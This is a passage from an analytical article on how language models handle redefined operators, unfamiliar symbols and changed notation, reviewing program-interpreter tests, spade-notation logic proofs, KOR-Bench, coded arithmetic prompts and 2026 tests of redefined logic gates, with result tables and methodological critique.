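| Model | No rules given | Ordinary, K | Ordinary, SS | Swap, K | Swap, SS | Rare, K | Rare, SS |
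|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B* | 81% | 77% | 69% | 8% | 3% | 56% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B* | 75% | 75% | 77% | 3% | 2% | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini* | 68% | 78% | 65% | 2% | 3% | 38% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84% | 93% | 95% | 21% | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 98% | 71% | 7% | 82% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 100% | 41% | 63% | 84% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
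| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 98% | 94% | 100% |

The three models marked with an asterisk are not reasoning models, but they were prompted to write a chain of thought. They almost never got the swapped programs right, although they did fairly well with rare symbols. The ordinary meanings therefore seem to be the main obstacle. When Thimmaiah and colleagues read failed answers to the swapped programs, they found that the models had mostly used those meanings.

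Asking for a chain of thought more than doubled the non-reasoning models' accuracy under the ordinary rules but usually lowered it slightly under the swapped rules. This makes sense if the models were carefully running the program with the ordinary meanings even after the swap, since they would then reliably reach the wrong answer.

The reasoning models varied greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, lost almost no accuracy under the swap, so a model of that generation could already follow redefined operators through a short program. In the first column, GPT-5-mini got every program right without seeing any rules, which shows why the ordinary rules are a poor test of rule-following.

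QwQ scored 71% on the swap with K rules but 7% with small-step rules. The notation may partly explain the gap. A small-step rule for the swapped + presumably rewrites v1 + v2 as v3, where v3 = v1 − v2. The minus sign in that equation has its ordinary meaning, but a reader could easily apply the swap to it as well, which turns it back into addition. K avoids this by writing ordinary subtraction as "-Int". This explanation is untested, and it doesn't fit o3-mini, which did better with small-step rules.

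The rare letters might also have caused errors because models split them into several tokens. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that take up one token each, and accuracy did not improve. With small-step rules and a chain of thought, it fell from 21.8% to 19.3%.

### Longer programs and individual rules

The researchers gave three of the reasoning models two harder sets of programs. Another language model had translated one set from C++, and a random program generator had produced the other. These are the results for two of the models with small-step rules:

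| Programs | Median lines | Model | Ordinary | Swap | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 106 | GPT-5-mini | 95% | 65% | 90% |
| Translated | 106 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| Generated | 794 | GPT-5-mini | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| Generated | 794 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 39% | 47% |

On the generated programs, rare symbols lowered performance nearly as much as swapped operators did, so the operators' old meanings can't explain most of the drop. The models apparently had trouble following any unfamiliar rules throughout such a long program.

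Another task gave the models a single statement and asked which numbered rules an interpreter would apply to it, and in what order. The swap did much less harm here. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell from 79% to 66% with K rules, compared with a fall from 93% to 21% when it had to predict final values. To find the rule for +, a model can often look for the rule that contains a +, without working out what the rule does.

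In the hardest task, models had to give every step of a program's execution, with the rule applied and the value of each variable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 32% under the ordinary small-step rules and 35% under the swap. Most non-reasoning models scored zero even under the ordinary rules, so this task reveals little about the effect of redefinition.

### Likely code and correct execution

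The Python test and the interpreter test measure quite different things. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested most of their models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to different continuations. A model trained to predict text could give the wrong answer while still representing what the swap does. Because programmers hardly ever swap `len` and `open` at the top of a real file, the model might treat the line as a mistake or a joke and assign a higher probability to ordinary code.

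A model with zero accuracy could also still write the correct code sometimes. If it would write the usual version on 90% of attempts and the correct one on 10%, the comparison counts the item as a failure every time.

A model acting as an interpreter must work out what the program does, so knowing what code people usually write isn't enough. It must apply the changed rules to the values from the previous step, and the result affects everything that follows. The model can simplify the task by translating the swapped operators back and then running the program as usual, which is a valid way to follow the rules and still requires it to carry out the calculation.

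The interpreter test also penalizes occasional errors much more heavily. A model that applies the new rule correctly to each operation with 95% probability gets a 20-operation program right only about 36% of the time. A low score can therefore come from occasional errors as well as from ignoring the rules. The comparison with rare symbols is useful here because those programs require just as many steps.

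### Predicting errors under changed rules

A follow-up from September 2026 made the task simpler. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it would break. They took 491 working programs and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, taking the remainder of a division by zero, and using an undeclared variable.

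These are the results for the three strongest models, all of which have downloadable weights, on the short human-written programs. The asterisk again marks a request for a chain of thought.

| Model | Ordinary, K | Ordinary, SS | Swap, K | Swap, SS | Rare, K | Rare, SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 98% | 77% | 71% | 98% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B* | 99% | 99% | 79% | 78% | 91% | 89% |
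| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B* | 99% | 97% | 81% | 78% | 72% | 68% |

Scores under the swap were 71–81%, far above the 3% and 21% that DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got when it had to predict final values, but most of these items hardly test the swap. The swap leaves `break`, `continue` and the remainder operator unchanged, and an undeclared variable is an error whatever `+` means. Only division by zero depends directly on a swapped operator. Under the swapped rules, `*` means division, so `3045 * 0` is an error, but a model using the ordinary meaning would treat it as a valid multiplication.

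Division by zero accounts for one item in six. A model that ignored the swap and made no other mistakes would therefore score about 83%, more than any of the three models did. The three models could have earned their scores while almost never applying the swap to the division-by-zero items. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, and that the strongest models' most common mistake on these short programs was to call a faulty program valid.

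The choice of errors can also explain why rare symbols hurt performance more than the swap across all the models, with a median loss of 32 points against 19, when Thimmaiah and colleagues had found the opposite. With rare symbols, a model has to look up which symbol means `break` before it can notice a misplaced `break`, while under the swap it can read the word directly.

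## Familiar operations written in unfamiliar symbols

Yan and colleagues wrote APPLE for AND, and Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote operators in a rare script. Both changed the symbols but kept the operations. Other researchers have made this kind of change their main test. A model can translate the new symbols back into the usual ones, so it should do about as well as before. If it does worse, either its skill depends partly on the usual notation or it makes mistakes in the translation.

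### Proofs with a spade

In *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*, Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025) asked five language models for short proofs in propositional logic. In half of the prompts, they replaced the usual arrow for IF-THEN (→) with the playing-card symbol ♠. Mathematicians regularly deal with similar changes in notation. Some logic texts write ⊃ instead of the arrow, and calculus has several notations for the derivative.

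The proofs use a Hilbert system, which has a list of axioms and very few rules of inference. An axiom is a formula that a proof may use without justification. This system has 14, and the shorter of the study's two proofs needs three of them:

| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| 6 | (φ → χ) → ((ψ → χ) → ((φ ∨ ψ) → χ)) |
| 7 | φ → (ψ → φ) |
| 10 | ¬φ → (φ → ψ) |

Here ∨ means OR and ¬ means NOT. Each Greek letter can stand for any formula, but it must stand for the same one throughout a single use of the axiom. Axiom 6 expresses reasoning by cases. If φ leads to χ and ψ leads to χ, then "φ or ψ" leads to χ.

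The only rule of inference is modus ponens. If a proof already contains "P → Q" and "P", it may add "Q".

The theorem to prove is (¬P ∨ Q) → (P → Q). For example, if either it is not raining or the street is wet, then the street is wet if it is raining. Written with the spade, the proof has five steps:

1. (¬P ♠ (P ♠ Q)) ♠ ((Q ♠ (P ♠ Q)) ♠ ((¬P ∨ Q) ♠ (P ♠ Q))). This is axiom 6 with ¬P for φ, Q for ψ and (P ♠ Q) for χ.
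2. ¬P ♠ (P ♠ Q). This is axiom 10.
3. (Q ♠ (P ♠ Q)) ♠ ((¬P ∨ Q) ♠ (P ♠ Q)). This follows from steps 1 and 2 by modus ponens.
4. Q ♠ (P ♠ Q). This is axiom 7.
5. (¬P ∨ Q) ♠ (P ♠ Q). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by modus ponens.

Every step only requires matching the shapes of formulas, so a model could write the proof without knowing what ♠ means. It could also work out the meaning, because axiom 7 and modus ponens determine the whole truth table of ♠, and both appeared in every prompt:

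- "True ♠ false" must be false, because otherwise modus ponens could lead from true statements to a false one.
- Axiom 7, φ ♠ (ψ ♠ φ), must always be true. When φ is true, "ψ ♠ true" therefore has to be true as well, whether ψ is true or false.
- When φ and ψ are both false, axiom 7 becomes "false ♠ (false ♠ false)". If "false ♠ false" were false, the whole formula would reduce to "false ♠ false" and be false too. So "false ♠ false" must be true.

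These are the four values of IF-THEN.

### Correct steps in the proofs

The study's other theorem derives P → R from the hypotheses P → Q and Q → R. For each theorem, the researchers gave the models either only the axioms needed or all 14, and collected three outputs per prompt. One of the researchers, who has a master's degree in mathematics, compared every output with a reference proof and could see the prompt, so they knew which symbol it used.

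The table shows the percentage of the reference proofs' steps that the models included and carried out correctly.

| Model | Needed axioms, → | Needed axioms, ♠ | All axioms, → | All axioms, ♠ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.67% | 72.00% | 66.67% | 33.33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.00% | 6.67% | 10.00% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.33% | 3.33% | 10.00% | 3.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 3.33% | 3.33% | 0% |
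| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dias-Alexiou and colleagues conclude that the spade lowered the quality of the proofs, "in particular" for the models with downloadable weights. The number of correct steps doesn't support singling out those models. The Llama and Gemma models got almost nothing right even with the arrow, so the spade could hardly make them worse. Only Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, did well enough with the arrow for a useful comparison between the two conditions.

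Claude's results come from very few proofs. Each reference proof has five steps, not counting the hypotheses, so six outputs give 30 steps. The percentages for Claude fit 26 of 30, 18 of 25, 20 of 30 and 10 of 30, which suggests that one output is missing from the 72% figure. The largest drop, from 20 correct steps to 10, equals the number of steps in two complete proofs. Steps in the same proof depend on each other, since a wrong substitution in axiom 6 usually spoils the steps that follow. The drop is therefore suggestive, but one or two bad outputs could account for much of it.

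With all 14 axioms, Claude included 86% of the reference proofs' steps before the change to the spade and still included 76% after it. It usually chose roughly the right steps but filled them in incorrectly. The share of axioms with correct substitutions fell from 44% to 17%, and the share of modus ponens uses that were correct fell from 83% to 42%.

Some of these lost steps may not have been mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that a theorem has many valid proofs, and a different proof would miss some of the reference steps. Different proofs are easier to find with all 14 axioms. In that condition, half of Claude's proofs with the spade used axioms that the reference proof doesn't need, but none with the arrow did. The researchers do not report how many outputs were valid as whole proofs, which would have shown whether the lost steps were mistakes. However, they found that Claude's proofs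 became less clear with the spade, so different proofs are unlikely to explain the entire drop.

Some of the errors may also have little to do with logic. The researchers grouped the annotator's comments by topic, and one group was about models failing to recognise the ♠ character.

### Fewer outside rules with the spade

The spade's one apparent benefit was higher compliance. The researchers call an output compliant if it contains a proof and uses only the hypotheses, axioms and rules of inference in the prompt. They report that average compliance rose from 43.85% with the arrow to 71.89% with the spade. But the ten values for each symbol in their table average 50.00% and 66.67%, so the rise was about 17 percentage points rather than 28. With all 14 axioms, compliance instead fell from 100% to 83% for Claude and from 67% to 50% for Llama 3.1.

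When the spade replaced the arrow, the main change was that the models used fewer unnecessary hypotheses and fewer rules from outside the prompt. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of outputs with each kind of extra material.

| Model | Unnecessary hypotheses | Rules not in the prompt | Unnecessary axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 | +27 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25 | −42 | 0 |
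| Llama 3 8B | −25 | −33 | −17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25 | −8 | +17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −42 | −8 | 0 |

The use of extra axioms did not fall overall. That column also counts axioms that were in the prompt but not in the reference proof, so it is a poor measure of material from outside the prompt.

Dias-Alexiou and colleagues suggest that a prompt with the arrow resembles proofs in the training text, which makes the model more likely to reproduce material from them, even if the task doesn't allow it. This could happen with the study's second theorem, which derives P → R from P → Q and Q → R. Many textbooks treat this step as a rule, called hypothetical syllogism, so a model that remembers the rule might cite it instead of proving it. With the spade, the prompt looks less like a textbook, so the model may be less likely to recall the rule.

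This is plausible, but the researchers also observe that some models wrote fewer steps of every kind with the spade. A proof with very few steps is unlikely to contain a forbidden one. With the spade and all 14 axioms, GPT-3.5 was 100% compliant but got only 7% of the steps right.

### New operators in KOR-Bench

Two theorems are too few to show how well models handle new notation in general. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) contains 125 rules with ten questions each. The rules are split equally among five categories: new mathematical operators, modified rules of logic, ciphers, puzzles, and questions set in fictional worlds such as Harry Potter's.

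The name stands for "knowledge-orthogonal reasoning". The idea is that the answer should depend on the rule in the prompt and not on what the model learned in training. Ma and colleagues express this with a quantity called β. Let P(R) be how strongly the rule alone supports the right answer, and P(R, K) how strongly the rule and background knowledge support it together. Then

β = (P(R, K) − P(R)) / P(R).

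If the rule alone gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, and background knowledge lowers this to 0.6, then β is −0.25. The definition allows β to be negative or at most slightly above zero, so background knowledge may lower the probability of the right answer but can raise it only slightly. The definition therefore covers both new symbols for familiar operations and familiar symbols with new meanings. One rule uses a diamond for raising to a power, so 2 ◇ 3 = 2³ = 8. Another redefines the percent sign so that a % b = a^b + √(ab).

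Some operators are less familiar. The rule for ※ applies to two whole numbers:

- If one number is a multiple of the other, divide the larger by the smaller and add 2.
- If neither is a multiple of the other, the result is 24.

One question asks for 25 ※ 5 ※ 14. Since 25 is a multiple of 5, 25 ※ 5 is 25/5 + 2 = 7. Since 14 is a multiple of 7, the final answer is 14/7 + 2 = 4. The paper prints an error in which the model correctly reached 7 but then wrote that 14 is not a multiple of 7 and answered 24. The mistake was in ordinary division rather than in the use of the new operator.

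Another printed error comes from an ambiguous question. The rule is A ○ B = (A + 3B) × (A + B), and the question asks for 2 ○ 3 ○ 4. Working from left to right gives 55 ○ 4 = 3,953, the answer in the key. The model worked from right to left and got 2 ○ 105 = 33,919. Ma and colleagues call this a critical error in the order of operations, but the rule as printed doesn't specify an order. Most people would probably start from the left, as they do with subtraction, though repeated powers conventionally start from the right.

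### A modified rule of logic

The logic rules in KOR-Bench change symbols, names and procedures from textbooks. One rule changes how the rows of a truth table are numbered. With four statements p, q, r and s, the formula "p AND NOT q AND r AND NOT s" is true only on the row where the values are true, false, true, false. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false gives 1010, which is ten in binary, so textbooks usually call the formula m₁₀. KOR-Bench requires hexadecimal (base 16), which uses the letters A to F for ten to fifteen, so the formula becomes m_A.

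The task is to write an always-true formula in four statements using this notation. The answer joins all 16 row formulas with OR, from m₀ to m_F. The model listed all 16 but called the last six m₁₀ to m₁₅. In hexadecimal, "10" means sixteen, and the table has no row with that number. The model got the logic right but kept the usual decimal numbering, a mild form of anchoring.

However, the rule's numbering examples, m₃ and m₇, do little to show the change because they look the same in decimal and hexadecimal. An example with m_A would have made the difference clear.

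The answer key also has at least one doubtful entry. A logic question asks for a symbolic version of "Only 2 is a prime number, 4 is a composite number", where F(x) means that x is prime. The key's answer is F(4) ⇒ F(2), which means "if 4 is prime, then 2 is prime". This leaves out that 4 is composite and that 2 is the only prime. If the key contains many such entries, even a perfect reasoner would lose points on the logic questions.

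### KOR-Bench scores in 2024 and later

These are the 2024 scores of several chat models, with 250 questions in each category:

| Model | Overall | Operators | Logic | Ciphers | Puzzles | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 72.9% | 88.8% | 63.2% | 82.8% | 36.8% | 92.8% |
| o1-mini | 70.2% | 82.8% | 61.2% | 79.6% | 35.6% | 91.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.0% | 88.4% | 67.2% | 33.2% | 14.8% | 91.2% |
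| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 86.0% | 52.4% | 42.8% | 16.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 54.7% | 93.2% | 56.8% | 26.8% | 8.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 60.4% | 28.8% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 86.4% |

Good models already handled the new operators well in 2024, and OpenAI's o1 reasoning models had no clear advantage on them. The o1 models led overall because of the ciphers and puzzles, which take many steps. A perfect score on the operators would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall result by only 2.3 points. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model follows a new definition.

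Logic rules average about 1,550 characters and operator rules 51, so the logic questions require much more reading. The lower scores on logic therefore don't show that new logical symbols are harder to learn than new mathematical ones.

The questions about fictional worlds measure anchoring directly, because Ma and colleagues recorded how often a model gave the answer that holds in real life. The model o1-preview did so on 13 of 250 questions (5.2%), which accounted for most of its 18 errors in that category. Models trained only to continue text did so more often, at rates of up to 36.8%.

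The researchers also told 16 models when an answer was wrong and asked them to try again. This raised accuracy by 10.4 points on average, mostly in the first two rounds. The gain is hard to interpret as self-correction because the feedback revealed which answers were wrong, and a model can use that to rule out options in multiple-choice questions.

KOR-Bench is still in use. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) uses it to study how the mix of training data affects different kinds of reasoning. The newest scores found in a short search are in *LLaDA2.1* (2026), a report on a model that generates text by repeatedly revising many words at once. It reports 69.44% for Ling-flash-2.0, 69.20% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and 65.12% for the new model, LLaDA2.1-flash, at its more accurate setting. Two months earlier, *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reported 68.96% and 68.00% for the first two models, so differences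 of about a point mean little.

These scores are close to o1-mini's in 2024 and about ten points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The search found no scores for the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score much higher. The newer reports give only overall scores, so they do not show whether models have improved on the operators.

KOR-Bench has no versions of its questions in ordinary notation, so it can't show how much the new symbols lower accuracy. One item defines a ¢ b as the logarithm of a to base b plus the logarithm of b to base a, and asks for the whole number X for which 3 ¢ X = 17/4. The answer is 81, because the two logarithms are then 1/4 and 4. One model stated the definition correctly but failed to solve the equation, answering 9. It could easily have failed on the same equation in ordinary notation.

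Two later benchmarks include the missing comparison between original and altered symbols. *A2RBench* (2026) gives models the same tasks before and after replacing familiar symbols, for example "0" with "a", and uses the difference in accuracy as a measure of dependence on those symbols. Khouja (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, changed the spelling in language puzzles without changing the reasoning needed to solve them. The best reasoning models' scores fell from about 0.59 to 0.48. This suggests that unfamiliar forms still hinder strong models, though part of the drop may instead occur because the new spelling keeps models from using what they already know of the language.

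### Sums that spell a question

A spade or ※ has little connection with the task, but ordinary words bring meanings that can distract from it. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, asked models to add two numbers after replacing the digits and signs with words. In one version, the words of the sum form a question. The prompt supplies the code:

| Sign | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | + | = |
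|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | answer | one | capital | what | is | of | , | in | the | studio | France | word |

The sum is then:

> what is the capital of France , answer in one word

Looking up each word and the comma gives "34825 + 6071 =". The correct answer is 40896, or "is answer the studio ," in the code. A model that answers "Paris" has responded to the question instead of doing the sum, even though the prompt says beforehand that the words represent a calculation and asks the model to perform it.

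The researchers used five sums with three to five digits per number. No sign appears twice in a sum, so they could encode each sum as a sentence without repeated words. They wrote every sum in five ways, from meaningless strings of letters to questions with one-word answers, and gave each model ten attempts at each version. Each percentage in the table is therefore based on 50 attempts.

| What the coded sum looks like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
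|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-4o got 94% of the sums right when they were written with meaningless strings, so it could evidently use an arbitrary code. Its accuracy fell by more than half when the code used meaningful words instead, although the arithmetic was the same. The meaning of the words was therefore a much bigger problem than the unfamiliar notation.

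GPT-4o always attempted the sum and never answered the question instead. Its errors were wrong totals, so the words interfered with the calculation. A modest rise in lookup errors could cause the drop in accuracy. The sums have ten signs on average, so if every failure came from misreading a sign, independently of the others, 94% accuracy would mean an error rate of about 0.6% per sign, and 40% accuracy would mean about 9%.

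In an informal trial, OpenAI's later model o3 answered 9496 when given the sum about the capital of France. Since 9496 is exactly 3425 + 6071, o3 seems to have left out the 8 in 34825 and then added correctly. The code writes 8 as "the", the easiest word in the sentence to skip without changing the question's meaning. De Leeuw and colleagues take the answer as a failure to perform basic addition. Although this was only one attempt, it points to a mistake in copying or translating the words rather than in arithmetic.

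The fall in accuracy for GPT-4o is too large to be random variation between attempts, but each version of the test has only five sentences. A model could score 40% by always getting the same two right and the other three wrong. Testing more sentences would show whether accuracy drops on questions in general or only on a few. The researchers also note that phrases such as "answer in one word" may have affected the results. A model might respond to such a phrase by giving a total without writing out the lookups, which would make mistakes more likely.

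GPT-4o and DeepSeek r1 also have exactly the same accuracy in four of the five rows. If all attempts were independent, this would happen only about once in 10,000 times, even for two equally good models. It would be more likely if both models consistently got the same sentences right or wrong. A copying error could also explain the match, and would affect the comparison between r1 and the other models.

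### Does a chain of thought make models easier to mislead?

De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought may be counterproductive in this task. Only the two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek r1, ever answered the question instead of the sum. r1 was also less accurate than DeepSeek v3, which isn't a reasoning model. The researchers think that repeating the misleading words in a chain of thought could draw the model's attention to them.

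The o1 results are strong evidence against a general harm. It scored 94% on the one-word questions, while GPT-4o, the OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, scored 40%. Across all five versions, o1 attempted 247 of the 250 sums and got all of them right. The other three times, it answered the question instead of the sum. Even if o1 and GPT-4o were equally likely to make this mistake, a split of three to none in 50 attempts each would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

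The comparison between the DeepSeek models does not isolate the effect of the chain of thought either, because v3, which scored 88%, also writes out its reasoning as part of its answer. Two of the three models that produced intermediate steps therefore did very well, and one did badly. The models were also trained differently, so even the large gap between o1 and GPT-4o does not show how much the steps themselves helped.

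DeepSeek r1 had some trouble that fits the researchers' explanation. In its 50 attempts at the one-word questions, it gave 20 correct totals and 17 wrong ones, answered the question itself five times, and was confused or gave no usable answer in the other eight. In some of the confused responses, models computed the sum and then gave a different final answer. A chain of thought can evidently go wrong in this way, though o1's results show that it doesn't have to.

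A better test would give the coded sums to the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off, as Andrieu and Sileo did with DeepSeek V4 Flash on a different task.

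## Redefined operators and logic gates in 2026 models

In February 2026, Thota and colleagues published a test of redefined operators and logic gates on three commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These models followed most of the redefinitions, whereas in an earlier test, models from early 2024 adapted to the swap of AND and OR less than 5% of the time. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and the newer one contains only seven redefinitions. It also raises the question, which earlier tests mostly avoided, of whether a model should follow a redefinition that looks like a mistake.

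### Unstated assumptions

The benchmark has 30 short prompts about Boolean algebra and digital circuits. Each model answered each prompt once, without tools. Thota and colleagues mainly looked for semantic override, their name for anchoring. They also looked for "assumption injection", where a model fills a gap in the question with an unstated assumption.

One prompt concerns a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit and has a reset input that clears the bit to 0. Some flip-flops reset when this input is 1 and others when it is 0. The prompt gives the reset input as 1 without specifying the type, and all three models answered that the stored bit becomes 0. If the flip-flop resets on 0, a reset input of 1 does nothing, so the stored bit depends on the other inputs.

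The researchers therefore gave every prompt one of two labels. A "Solve" prompt has one right answer under its stated definitions, which the model has to give. A "Flag" prompt is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and the model has to point this out. It can ask for the missing information or answer under a stated assumption. A confident guess counts as wrong because it hides the gap from the reader, and different models may guess differently. For example, when asked for "A OR NOT A" in a circuit where several outputs share one wire, Claude and Gemini answered 1 and GPT answered 0. Either can be right, depending on whether a high or a low voltage stands for 1.

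This is a sensible standard for circuit design, but some of the marking seems too strict. In one prompt, the models had to say what a flip-flop stores "after clock". Some flip-flops copy their input when the clock signal rises and others when it falls, and all three models lost the mark for not mentioning this. But both types give the same answer if the input stays constant throughout the clock pulse.

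Gemini also lost a mark for answering that ½ AND 1 is ½. Its answer assumed fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. The standard versions of AND in fuzzy logic all give ½ here, because x AND 1 equals x in each of them. The only ambiguity is whether the question was about fuzzy logic.

### Scores on the five families

Thota and colleagues sorted the prompts into five families and reported each model's accuracy as a percentage. The prompt counts below are the only ones that fit those percentages and add up to 30.

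| Family | Prompts | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined operators and gates | 7 | 6 (85.7%) | 6 (85.7%) | 5 (71.4%) |
| Ambiguous hardware terms | 6 | 6 (100%) | 5 (83.3%) | 6 (100%) |
| Missing information | 7 | 6 (85.7%) | 7 (100%) | 5 (71.4%) |
| Contradictions | 5 | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 4 (80%) |
| Questions that are easy to misread | 5 | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 4 (80%) |

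With seven redefinitions, one answer changes a model's score by 14 percentage points. Six correct answers out of seven are compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to nearly 100%. Gemini and the other two models differ by one answer, which is too small a difference to determine which model follows redefinitions best.

The seven prompts may also differ in difficulty. The researchers' examples for this family include "⊗ means OR", where the symbol has little usual meaning to override. If several of the seven are like this, the rate on prompts that contradict a familiar meaning could be well below 86%.

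### Simplifying AB + A′B

One redefinition uses circuit-design notation, in which AB means "A AND B", A + B means "A OR B" and A′ means "NOT A". The prompt redefines AB as A + B, and the model has to simplify AB + A′B.

Under the usual meanings, the expression AB + A′B is true whenever B is true, regardless of A, so it simplifies to B. Under the new definition, AB becomes A + B and A′B becomes A′ + B. The whole expression is then A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or A′ is true, so the correct answer is 1.

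GPT and Gemini both answered B. Claude applied the definition.

A model could also make a different mistake here, by replacing only the exact letters "AB" and leaving A′B as it is:

| How the model applies the definition | Expression | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| To every product | (A + B) + (A′ + B) | 1 |
| Only to the letters "AB" | (A + B) + A′B | A + B |
| Not at all | AB + A′B | B |

The item is well designed because each reading gives a different answer. GPT and Gemini answered B, so they evidently did not apply the definition even to the first term.

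The wording may have contributed to this. The list of failed prompts gives the redefinition as "AB = A + B", which can be read as a definition of AB or as a fact about A and B. As a fact, it means that A AND B has the same value as A OR B, which is true exactly when A and B are equal. The product then keeps its usual meaning, and B is a correct answer. The list describes the item as a "custom operator", so the prompt may have made clear that the equation was a definition. A tester could avoid the ambiguity by writing "in this question, a product such as XY means X OR Y".

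### Is the old meaning to blame?

The natural explanation for the answer B is that the usual meaning of a product interfered. A tester can check this by giving operators invented names, much as the program tests used rare symbols.

In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) tested whether five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, follow stated definitions of logical operators. They gave each operator's truth table in the prompt and asked for the value of a chain of operations. One invented operator, ZENT, has the same truth table as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In chains of five operations, the models scored 98–100% on XOR and 96–100% on ZENT. Results were more uneven in shorter chains. With two operations, QwQ 32B scored 98% on XOR and 74% on ZENT, while GPT-4o scored 62% on XOR and 82% on ZENT.

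These models could usually apply a stated truth table under a new name, so a general problem with definitions is a less likely explanation for the failures on AB + A′B. That explanation is still possible, since the models are different.

Familiar operators may interfere even when they aren't named. Rao and colleagues also invented DREM, which is true when both inputs are the same. In chains of two operations, Claude Sonnet 4 made 14 mistakes with DREM, and every wrong answer matched what AND would have given. Some of these matches could come from a tendency to answer "false", because a chain of ANDs is nearly always false. On this task, about three in four wrong "false" answers would match AND by coincidence, so the chance of all 14 matching would be about 2%. This is moderate evidence that the model was using AND.

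Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured interference more directly in 11 small open models. In one prompt, Wang defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". The control prompt did the same with "class", a more neutral word. For both prompts, Wang compared the probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", which is related to the usual meaning of "doctor".

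Google's Gemma-2-2B gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital" when the prompt redefined "doctor", and about 19 million times when it redefined "class". "Forest" was the right word in both cases, so scoring answers only as right or wrong would have shown no difference. The average effect was in the same direction for all 11 models. Semantic override may therefore be the extreme case of an interference that is present even when the answer is correct.

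The effect was smallest when Wang redefined a word as its opposite, such as "small" as "big". Of the four types of redefinition, this is the closest to exchanging AND and OR. However, the prompts for opposites asked for a synonym instead of a related word, so comparing them with the other types isn't entirely fair.

### A NAND gate described as an AND gate

Another prompt describes a NAND gate that "outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1", which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude rejected the description and used the usual truth table for NAND. GPT accepted it and treated the gate as an AND gate. Thota and colleagues count Claude's response as semantic override, which they consider a failure if the scoring requires the model to follow the prompt's definition.

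A model has good reason to follow the prompt's description of a gate. Gate names are conventions, so a prompt can redefine one without stating anything false. Someone who writes an exam question about an unusual gate wants an answer about that gate, not the textbook one.

But the description could also be a typing error. A real NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, so the prompt differs from a correct description by a single digit. If it is an error, a model that follows the description without comment will give the wrong output for every combination of inputs. The quoted wording has no phrase such as "in this problem" to mark the description as a redefinition.

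The benchmark gives models credit for rejecting other false-looking statements. One prompt presents a "Reverse Absorption Law", A + AB = B, and Claude and GPT got the mark by rejecting it and giving the correct law, A + AB = A. This case differs from the gate description because the supposed law doesn't follow from anything and fails under the usual meanings. If A is true and B is false, the left side is true and the right side is false. A description of a gate can't fail in this way if it is a definition, but the model has to decide from one sentence whether the writer is defining something or making a mistake.

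The model can answer that the gate as described outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and also point out that a standard NAND gate would output 0. This takes only one extra sentence and is useful whether or not the writer made a mistake. It would presumably also pass as a "Solve" answer, since it contains the right value under the stated definition. Claude's response was worse because it left out the answer for the gate as described, though giving only that answer would also have been worse, since the writer wouldn't have been told that a standard NAND gate behaves differently.

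A better test would present the same description in two prompts. One could say "for this exercise, NAND means the following", and the other could say that a student copied the description from a textbook. A model with good judgement would follow the first without objecting and question the second.

### How readily models accept a new meaning

Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, made this kind of comparison with ordinary words. They gave 150 Mandarin nouns new meanings, so that the word for "programmer", for example, meant "apple", and asked nine models, including GPT-5.5, to translate sentences into English. The table shows how often, averaged over the models, the translation used only the new meaning when the old and new meanings came from different categories.

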